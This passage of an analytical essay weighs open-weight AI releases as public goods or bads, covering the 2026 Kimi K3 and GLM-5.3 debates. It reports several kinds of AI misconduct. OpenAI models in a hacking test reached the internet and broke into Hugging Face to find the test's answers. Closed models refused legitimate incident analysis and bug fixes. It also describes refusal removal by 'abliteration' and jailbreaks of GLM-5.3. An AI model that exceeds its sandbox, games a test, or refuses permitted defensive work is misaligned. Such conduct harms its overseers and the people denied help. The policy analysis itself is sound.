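# When the open release of dangerous AI capabilities is a public good and when it is a public bad

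## Open-weight release, public goods and public bads

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that turn an input into an answer, so publishing them gives away the working model. Most such releases are uncontroversial. The dispute is over dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that materially help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or developing biological weapons. Releasing a model with such abilities equips both defenders and attackers, and the consequences reach people who had no part in the decision. The economic theory of public goods covers things that reach everyone whether or not they asked for them, so it supplies the terms for judging a release.

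### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The New York Times reported that officials in Washington discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models (summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*).

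On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against such restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories. A later copy of the same text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273, including Google and OpenAI, and press counts vary by date. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but replied that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

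Anthropic was the only leading American developer to stay out, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried more about powerful open models than powerful closed ones, because developers can hardly put guardrails on open models, monitor their use or withdraw them. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

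Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its points on access and customers' control, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while countermeasures take years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model. Critics accused both sides of presenting commercial interest as principle. Washington shelved the restrictions for the time being, and on 4 August the White House told American developers that its voluntary testing programme would leave out their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

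### What a developer publishes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of model release, from complete secrecy to publishing everything without restrictions.

With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls. Customers use it through an app or a programming interface, and some developers let them fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The developer sees the requests and can refuse them, ban an account, fix a fault for everyone on the same day or switch the model off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic used these powers in 2026 when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

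With open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online as files. Anyone with enough hardware, owned or rented, can run them without asking.

Full open source also includes the training code and information about the training data, under a licence that permits nearly any use. Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but few qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, examined 16 notable open releases in September 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing parts matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to repeat the training, but an attacker can do without them. For misuse, the important distinction is therefore between hosted access and downloadable weights.

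In late 2026, most of the strong open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, chiefly Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them. It scored 337 on an index where the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By his figures, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, open models were roughly two to six months behind closed ones at release. American companies also release open weights, including Amazon's Ergo, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Meta's Llama family and a smaller model from Thinking Machines, Inkling-Small. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and that Chinese laboratories had built seven of those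 eight.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Their view has some credibility because they work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open weights.

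Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's files, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer also gives up most of its means of limiting harm after release. It cannot see who uses the model, trace an attack back to a user, or make anyone install a corrected version.

A model's built-in safeguards offer weak protection once its weights are released. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A popular shortcut, "abliteration", removes the part of the model's workings that produces refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". Once one skilled person has modified a model, everyone else can download the result.

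A licence does not restore control either, and it may worsen the balance between good and bad uses. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta's licence for Llama is explicitly revocable. If Meta revoked it, presumably law-abiding companies would stop using the model and criminals would carry on. Amodei objected similarly to banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

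The permanence of an open release also benefits honest users. A hospital or ministry that builds on a hosted model can lose it when the provider changes its terms or withdraws the service, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. A developer cannot give the hospital this guarantee without also giving it to attackers, so the checks have to come before publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse among its priorities, with testers deliberately retraining the model for harm. It also treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest, since weights released in one country are available in all of them.

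### Two tests: depletion and exclusion

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can stop people from using them. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) traces this scheme to Paul Samuelson, who defined the pure public good in 1954, and James Buchanan, who covered the goods between public and private in 1965.

A public good is something beneficial that is not used up when people use it and that nobody can be prevented from using. A public bad is something harmful whose effects people cannot opt out of, and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's. A club good is not used up either, but a gatekeeper can exclude outsiders, as with a hosted model that only vetted users can access.

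| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No, copying a file leaves the original intact | No, once copies circulate | Public, for better or worse |
| Hosted model | Hardly, until the servers are full | Yes, the provider can vet, charge or ban | Club good |
| Computing power | Yes, a busy chip cannot take another job | Yes, its owner decides | Private good |
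| A repaired flaw in common software | No | No, everyone who runs the repaired version is safer | Public good |
| An epidemic that an attacker starts | No, one victim does not use up the danger | No, people cannot opt out | Public bad |

The tests describe how far an effect spreads, but not whether it is welcome. Zhang and Zhang combine the two in their measure of "publicness". They score five model families from 0 to 1 on freedom from congestion, openness and net benefit to others, then average the three scores. Meta's Llama ranks first with 0.77, Alibaba's Qwen scores 0.63 and ChatGPT ranks last with 0.38. Because the weights are equal, a perfectly open and uncongested model that did nothing except harm would score 1, 1 and 0, and its average of 0.67 would place it above Qwen. For dangerous capabilities, it is better to assess reach and value separately.

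The table also shows why "public good" is a loose description of the weights. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, which takes chips, electricity and engineers. Kimi K3 occupies about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla said that most people who hold such a model cannot run it. On its chart of hardware needs, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

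Tan and colleagues conclude that frontier models are impure public goods or club goods. They compare the models to a library whose books are free to all, but whose catalogue has grown so large that only readers who can pay a guide can find anything. They propose public funding for running models as well as training them.

The argument holds for use of the model, including use by attackers. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because others lack the hardware and the skill. These requirements limit misuse, but less than a gatekeeper would. Many companies rent out computing power or host open models for a fee, so a customer refused by one can try another. Smaller models also improve, so a given ability needs less hardware each year.

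The argument does not cover the effects of using a model. People without chips can still catch a disease that an attacker made with a model's help, or lose hospital care because criminals locked the hospital's computers. They can also benefit when a security team uses the same model to find and repair a flaw. Access to a model can therefore be as restricted as access to a club, while the effects of its use, good or bad, are fully public.

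### One release, different populations

The same release can leave one population better off and another worse off, because people differ in their access to the model but are all exposed to its misuse. Those who gain most are people whom hosted models serve badly, including speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, institutions that are not allowed to send their records off-site, and researchers who need to look inside a model. Security defenders sometimes benefit for the same reason. CBS News reported that when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack.

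A population that already has a good hosted model gains much less from an open release than one without, and the release exposes it to the same attackers. Suppose that a release brings 8 units of benefit a year to population A, which had no such model, and 1 unit to population B, which had one. If each also bears 3 units of added harm, A has a net gain of 5 units and B has a net loss of 2. A can then fairly call the release a public good, and B can fairly call it a public bad. The combined result is a net gain of 3 units, but adding the two figures assumes that A's gain can make up for B's loss, and nobody in B agreed to that exchange.

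### Adding up a release

An estimate of a release's harm should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could do without it. The baseline includes search engines, textbooks, hosted models and substitutes, which are other routes to a comparable capability, such as a rival's release, theft or independent development. If attackers already have an equally good open model, releasing a second one adds little risk.

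The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a known weakness of this measure, which is that small increases in risk accumulate. Seven releases that each raise the yearly risk of a serious attack by a tenth will nearly double it, even though each looked tolerable compared with the one before. A developer who judges marginal risk therefore has to state the baseline, and a government may reasonably choose an earlier one than a developer would. The choice of comparison also determines which dangers are counted. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control over AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

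The full accounting is benefits, minus added harm, minus the losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of open-weight release, contains a compact version. Measured against keeping the model under control, and with the symbols slightly simplified, the value of a release is

$$\frac{b + d - m}{\rho} - L$$

Here *b* is the added benefit from ordinary use each year, *d* is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year, and *m* is the added misuse each year. Dividing by the discount rate ρ converts a steady yearly flow to its present value. *L* is a one-time loss from release. The paper derives the formula for a case in which a hostile state already has a substitute, so *m* covers only opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and act when access is cheap and easy. The formula applies more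 widely if *m* stands for all added harm.

*L* needs its own entry because *m* covers only the harm expected on the day of release, and that expectation may be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 6, *d* is 3, *m* is 5 and the discount rate is 5 per cent, so the yearly surplus of 4 is worth 80 today. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the testers missed an ability that lets attackers, who have no substitute for it, do 50 units of damage a year. A company that hosts the model notices after a year and withdraws it, after about 50 units of damage. If the weights are published, the damage continues until defences catch up. If that takes five years, the expected extra loss compared with hosting is about 17, and the release is worth 63. If defences never catch up, the expected extra loss is about 95, and the release is worth minus 15.

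## What a release gives to defenders, attackers and everyone else

In the formula above, *d* is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year and *m* is the harm that added misuse causes. Both depend heavily on the capability, so anyone estimating them has to take one capability at a time. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it, but a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus does much less for the doctors who would have to treat the victims.

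### When publication favours defenders

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders need to study the threat, and that secrecy rarely works. Two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of the model to show how easy it was. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the critics' arguments, which often hold for software flaws, also hold for AI.

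They asked whether attackers would work out the knowledge or learn it from each other without publication, and whether attackers have the skill and resources to apply it. Publication adds most for people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Published weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train a model. They also asked whether defenders already know of the threat, whether defenders can absorb the new knowledge and find a remedy, and whether the remedy can reach everyone who needs it.

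Shevlane and Dafoe would have each developer ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This deliberately rules out a common argument among developers, that a release does no harm because a rival will soon publish something similar. Assessments of marginal risk allow that argument because they treat a rival's release as a substitute. If every developer uses it, each release looks harmless and the field ends up publishing everything.

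Fields differ most in whether a remedy exists and how fast it spreads, as their examples show.

| Knowledge | Is there a good remedy? | How does the remedy reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or at once on a website |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Someone has to change the locks, building by building |
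| How to fake a person's voice | Detection software, which attackers can learn to evade | People have to change how they recognise each other |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, though there is still no HIV vaccine | Slowly, through health systems |
| How to enrich uranium | None that protects a city | It does not, as there is none to spread |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update can correct.

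The favourable view of software disclosure concerns a single flaw, which researchers usually make public after the maker has had time to fix it. Releasing a model that finds flaws gives makers no such warning, and people can use the model to find flaws in any program. The argument for disclosure therefore applies to such a release only if defenders use the model at least as quickly as attackers do.

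### From flaw to repair

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and use it on a person or organisation that runs the program. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. Users stay vulnerable until they do. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing code for both sides. It speeds up testing less, and installation least, because an organisation such as a hospital may update its machines only a few times a year.

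Defenders can act first, because a company can run the model over new code before selling it. An attacker with the same model will then find fewer flaws. This advantage shrinks once the program is in use, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If users take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to develop an exploit from it, users are exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' work to one day, users are exposed for 29 days, and they would have to install the patch within 11 days to be no worse off than before.

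In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-assisted attacks. According to Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, the agencies believed that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that nobody could now restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users.

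The best evidence of what defenders can do comes from a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it considered able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, including 271 in an early version of the Firefox browser and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. These figures count flaws found, whether or not they were repaired, and Anthropic had chosen the people who found them. The programme shows that defenders can make heavy use of such a capability, but it does not show that they need the weights to do so.

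### The case that defenders gain more

Security researcher Joshua Saxe makes one of the fullest arguments for the defenders in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software and networks under attack, so they can check these before attackers do. Saxe adds that AI does little for skilled, well-funded attackers, because they can already break into any organisation they like. In his view, defenders are losing and so have strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

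He also points out that tools for writing convincing scam messages have been widely available for years, but attackers have not transformed their operations with them. In his reading, threat reports from the large AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly describe AI improving existing tactics, such as reconnaissance and tricking people into giving up passwords.

The argument is strongest for large software companies, which have the staff and computers to check their own code. It is weaker for a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies depend on, or for a town council with one technician. Defenders have a lot of computing power in total, but the weakest systems don't have it, and attackers can choose to target those. Saxe's point about skilled teams also leaves out people who could not break into anything before, and how many of them there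 are is a separate question.

Saxe himself made the best argument against open weights in particular in an earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He explained that until June 2026, attackers could use a leading model only on the provider's computers. The provider kept logs, so an attacker who was discovered also exposed his methods, tools and targets. Saxe thought this had discouraged many attackers from using AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could do such work on eight specialised chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He predicted that criminals would soon sell access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

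In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an analyst at the security firm Halcyon said that criminals who used to buy purpose-built malicious models from each other could now make their own.

Logging does help providers catch people who misuse their models. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It disrupted the activity in each case and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies. The report covers only the misuse Anthropic noticed, so we can't tell from it how much went undetected. Anthropic also thought that AI's help with every stage of an attack was more dangerous than its ability to write exploits. If so, faster patching will solve only part of the problem, because patches don't stop employees from believing well-written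 messages.

Saxe wants the strongest closed models to be widely available under monitoring, so that defenders have the best tools. His argument for open weights is mainly strategic. If American companies abandon open models, he expects much of the democratic world's software to run on models under indirect Chinese control, which he considers more dangerous than the help attackers would get from open models. He accepts that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability that they could use unmonitored. His claim that defenders gain more than attackers therefore supports broad hosted access better than it supports publishing weights.

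### The tests of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic published its own tests of the model on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build working exploits from start to finish, and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They also said that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

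Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. In another session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Anthropic reported those flaws to the browser's maintainer.

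In a smaller experiment, researchers gave the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. At that price, an attacker can afford to try every newly announced flaw in the days between a patch's release and its installation.

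GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got round its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers also modified GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 per cent and 2 per cent, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. Other developers had posted modified versions within days of the launch.

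Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its verdict needs support from other sources, and there is a good deal of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far, and put it about four months behind the American frontier. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

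These results may overstate the danger. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so some apparent discoveries may have been recollections. This is less reassuring where attackers target known flaws that users have not yet patched. Anthropic's own researchers ran its experiments in isolated environments, and an expert may contribute more in 20 minutes than a beginner does in a week. The results show that skilled people can now work much faster and more cheaply, but they are weaker evidence of what beginners can do.

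The tests support a large figure for *m*, but they do not measure how many flaws defenders would find and repair with GLM-5.3, or how many of those defenders already had something better. Most of the published evidence on cyber capabilities has this gap, partly because exploits in a laboratory are much easier to count than attacks that defenders prevented.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Defenders used an open-weight model in one incident in July 2026. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved from one group of computers to the next. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models.

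The investigators wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading hosted models, but analysing the attack required submitting the attacker's real commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, where the team would have expected it to take days. The analysis sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

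OpenAI had caused the attack by accident. It acknowledged that its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. It also confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies made contact.

Supporters of open models emphasized the episode. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited it in a post reported by SiliconANGLE (2026) to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency. It wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

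The incident better supports the narrower lesson. It proves that safeguards can lock out a legitimate defender when it most needs help, and that an open-weight model can fill the gap. It doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face has its own chips and some of the world's most experienced users of open models, and most victims of a break-in have neither. The company also makes its money from open models and so has an interest in promoting them, though OpenAI's account confirms the essential facts.

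Hugging Face needed a model to read records, which takes much less skill than building exploits. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of a closed model from February 2026, so a model about five months behind the frontier was good enough. The case is therefore weak evidence for releasing models with stronger hacking skills. A provider could also have reduced the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted version, but keeping the stolen credentials in-house required a model that Hugging Face could run itself.

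The incident provides no evidence about how much open weights help attackers, because the intruder was a closed developer's system. It does offer more ordinary lessons that apply however a model is released. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating the machines that run untrusted code, watching credentials closely and testing investigators' tools on real attack material beforehand.

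### Biology, where the remedy is slow

In biology, the defenders' last steps take far longer. After an attack, doctors have to notice an outbreak and laboratories have to identify the cause. Companies then have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it, possibly to several billion people. AI may shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still be slow, and people would fall ill in the meantime. For some viruses, there may be no good vaccine.

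This delay is why Amodei chose biology as his example in July 2026. Shevlane and Dafoe had similarly concluded that publishing research on making pathogens loses its main way of improving protection when no effective treatment can follow within a reasonable time.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the welfare model that supplied the earlier formula, contains a ratio that expresses the difference. Let a release raise attackers' capability by *x* units and defenders' by *y* units. Each unit in attackers' hands causes harm α, and each unit in defenders' hands prevents harm β. Leaving aside the losses that come from being unable to recall a release, it reduces total harm when

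$$\beta y > \alpha x, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{y}{x} > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls α/β the exchange rate between offence and defence, where α is the harm caused by each unit attackers gain and β is the harm prevented by each unit defenders gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a release gives attackers 2 units and defenders 3. If α and β are both 1, as they might be for software, the release causes 2 units of harm and prevents 3. If α is 10 and β is still 1, as might be the case for biology, the release causes 20 units of harm and prevents 3. Defenders would then have to gain more than 20 units for the release to prevent more harm than it causes. Governments can lower the ratio, for instance by requiring automatic updates or building vaccine factories in advance, but in biology this takes years.

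Sceptics doubt the argument's assumption that a would-be attacker lacks only a model's help to make a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and other people can control access to those. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, lists synthetic biology companies among the parties that can stop misuse at a later stage, by controlling what they sell and to whom. If those controls work, knowledge from a model helps an attacker less than it seems to.

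Evidence on beginners should decide between these views, but there is little of it. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much further untrained people get with a model than similar people get with only books and search engines. A commentary in AI Frontiers quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which said it was unclear how much AI affected bad actors' real-world ability to make or use pandemic pathogens. The commentary goes further, saying that even the best models of the time gave bad actors negligible advantages. Anthropic's account bans in 2026, described earlier, show that some people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, but they don't show how far a model would have taken them.

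That commentary dates from August 2025, and developments in software since then are a reason to be careful with it, because a finding of negligible advantage can go out of date within a year. The commentary relied on the same 2025 report when it called AI's effect on the balance between cyberattack and defence unclear. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that a downloadable model had found new flaws in a browser and turned them into a working attack in about a day.

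Researchers will also find it harder to settle the question in biology. In software, they can let a model attack a simulated network hundreds of times and count its successes. A complete test in biology would require making the weapon, so they must rely on written questions, harmless substitutes and partial tasks, which give only limited evidence about the whole. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a large effect on real attacks, but their critics can answer that a lack of proof is a weak reason to take an irreversible step when the potential harm is this large.

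### Research, privacy, prices and power

A release also has effects beyond security, which Shevlane and Dafoe expressly left out of their framework. Open weights let outsiders such as auditors and regulators study a model directly, without the developer's permission, and look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to insert insecure code or repeat a government's propaganda. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that some experts compare this with Linux, the open operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works better for finding faults than for fixing them, because nobody can push a correction to copies already in circulation.

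Users can also adapt an open model to their own language, profession or records, and many of them know things about their field that the model's original developer wouldn't think to ask about. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers.

An open model lets an organization keep its data private without having to trust a provider. A company that hosts a model may promise not to look at a hospital's records, but the hospital has to rely on that promise. If the hospital runs an open model on its own machines, the records stay there. Customers without such machines benefit less, because they rent an open model from a hosting company and have to trust that company instead.

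Open models also push prices down, because any company can host the same weights and compete on price. Developers who found the leading closed models too expensive could get similar coding abilities from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the cost, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. People who never use an open model may also benefit if closed providers have to match its price.

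The most ambitious of these arguments is that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Tony Blair Institute, considers this the clearest reason for having them, according to Newsroom America. If offices, hospitals and ministries come to depend on three or four hosted models, the companies that own the models can set prices, decide which uses to allow and cut off anyone they choose. A government that wants to control what people do with AI then needs to pressure only a handful of firms. An open alternative limits this power even when few people use it, because customers can credibly threaten to leave. In that sense it protects everyone, as a public good does.

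The argument that open release spreads power has several difficulties. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, whether or not they publish it, and those that publish can stop at any time. AI Frontiers, which warns of "digital feudalism" under closed models, concedes that training is expensive. Open models can also make their users dependent on the companies that develop them. Saxe asks his readers to imagine 80 per cent of AI use in democracies running on models from companies that answer to Beijing, much as if China controlled Windows. A release also spreads power to criminals along with everyone else.

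Most users could get nearly all of these benefits from a model without the dangerous capabilities. A hospital that wants private record-keeping, or a small company that wants a cheaper assistant, does not need a model that can break into browsers. Security teams are the main exception, because their job is to find flaws. If only a few closed providers offer models that can do this, everyone else's safety depends on those providers' prices, rules and goodwill.

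### The harms of restriction

Opponents of restriction add that withholding a model also harms people. Hugging Face's blocked analysis is one example. Sacks gave another, saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. When a safeguard stops a defender from repairing a flaw in shared software, everyone who runs that software remains exposed, including people who have never used AI.

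Depending on a provider is also a risk, as Claude users discovered in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable the model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, worldwide. According to SecureWorld, Anthropic disputed the decision but complied within hours. The interruption was short, since Hugging Face was able to try Fable again in July, but it showed hospitals and ministries outside the United States that a US official could, without consulting them, switch off a tool they relied on.

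Monitoring can also harm honest customers, because the logs that expose an attacker record their questions too, which may include medical histories, legal strategy or criticism of a government. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts surveillance, dependency and exclusion among the harms of a restrictive policy. It also allows for sudden losses, such as a break-in at the provider, its capture by a government, or a service failure that affects all its customers at once. In the earlier formula, *L* is then the difference between the lasting losses from release and the one-time losses from control. The paper sets the losses from control to zero in its baseline and varies them in its wider calculations. If political capture is likely, the case for release is stronger than the baseline suggests.

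Laws can extend these harms beyond the models they are meant to restrict. AI Frontiers points to bills in Congress that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models without a licence. It also objects to liability rules that closed developers can meet more easily because they keep control of their models. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Waiting for that evidence would be too late for published weights, though it is sensible for most technologies because a government can still step in afterwards. The commentary accepts this in part. If necessary, it would have frontier developers obtain outside evaluations and explain their decision, which is close to what Amodei asks for.

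Some of the harms of restriction come from poor service, and providers can fix them without releasing the model. They can verify investigators, reduce mistaken refusals, give defenders early access and offer contracts that limit what they log. But no hosted service can guarantee a foreign ministry that the provider's own government will never read the ministry's requests or cut off its access. For users who need that guarantee, the only full solution is a model they can run themselves.

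## How the number of people with access changes the result

If a developer publishes a model's weights because a foreign ministry needs its own copy, everyone else gets them too. Whether the extra users make the release better or worse depends on how benefit and harm grow with the number of users, *n*.

Suppose that total benefit and total harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, with each user adding 3 units of benefit and 2 of harm on average. A thousand users then bring a net gain of 1,000 units, and a million users bring a net gain of a million. If each user instead added 2 units of benefit and 3 of harm, these gains would be losses of the same size. The number of users changes the size of the net effect, but not whether it is good or bad. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of a wide release by trying the model on a few thousand people and scaling up the result.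 Ordinary fraud roughly fits this pattern, because each fraudster harms only his own victims.

### When more users strengthen defence

Wide access may also make defenders more productive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts how widely defenders are spread as well as how capable they are. Extra maintainers work on different programs, in different languages and countries, and reach places that more copies of one security team's work would miss. Simplified slightly, the defenders' gain *y* from the earlier inequality becomes

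$$y = q + \eta k$$

Here *q* is what defenders gain from the model itself, *k* is the number of independent groups that use it for defence, and η is what each group adds. As before, the release reduces total harm when βy is greater than αx.

Suppose attackers gain 2 units and each unit does 4 units of harm, so the release causes 8 units of harm. Let *q* be 3, η be 0.05 and β be 1. If 40 groups take part, they prevent 5 units of harm and the release makes things worse. If 400 take part, they prevent 23 and the release makes things much better. The harm prevented equals the harm caused at 100 groups, and the release is a net benefit when more than 100 take part.

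The example holds the attackers' gain fixed as the number of defenders grows. That is reasonable if the attackers are a few states, but the number of casual attackers grows too. If the release equips enough of them to do 0.02 units of harm for every defending group, the break-even point rises from 100 groups to about 167. If they do 0.06 units, each new group comes with more harm than it prevents, so the release does net harm however many groups take part. Defenders also duplicate each other's work. A hundred teams that run the same model over the same popular program will find many of the same flaws, and someone still has to repair them.

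### When one misuse can harm everyone

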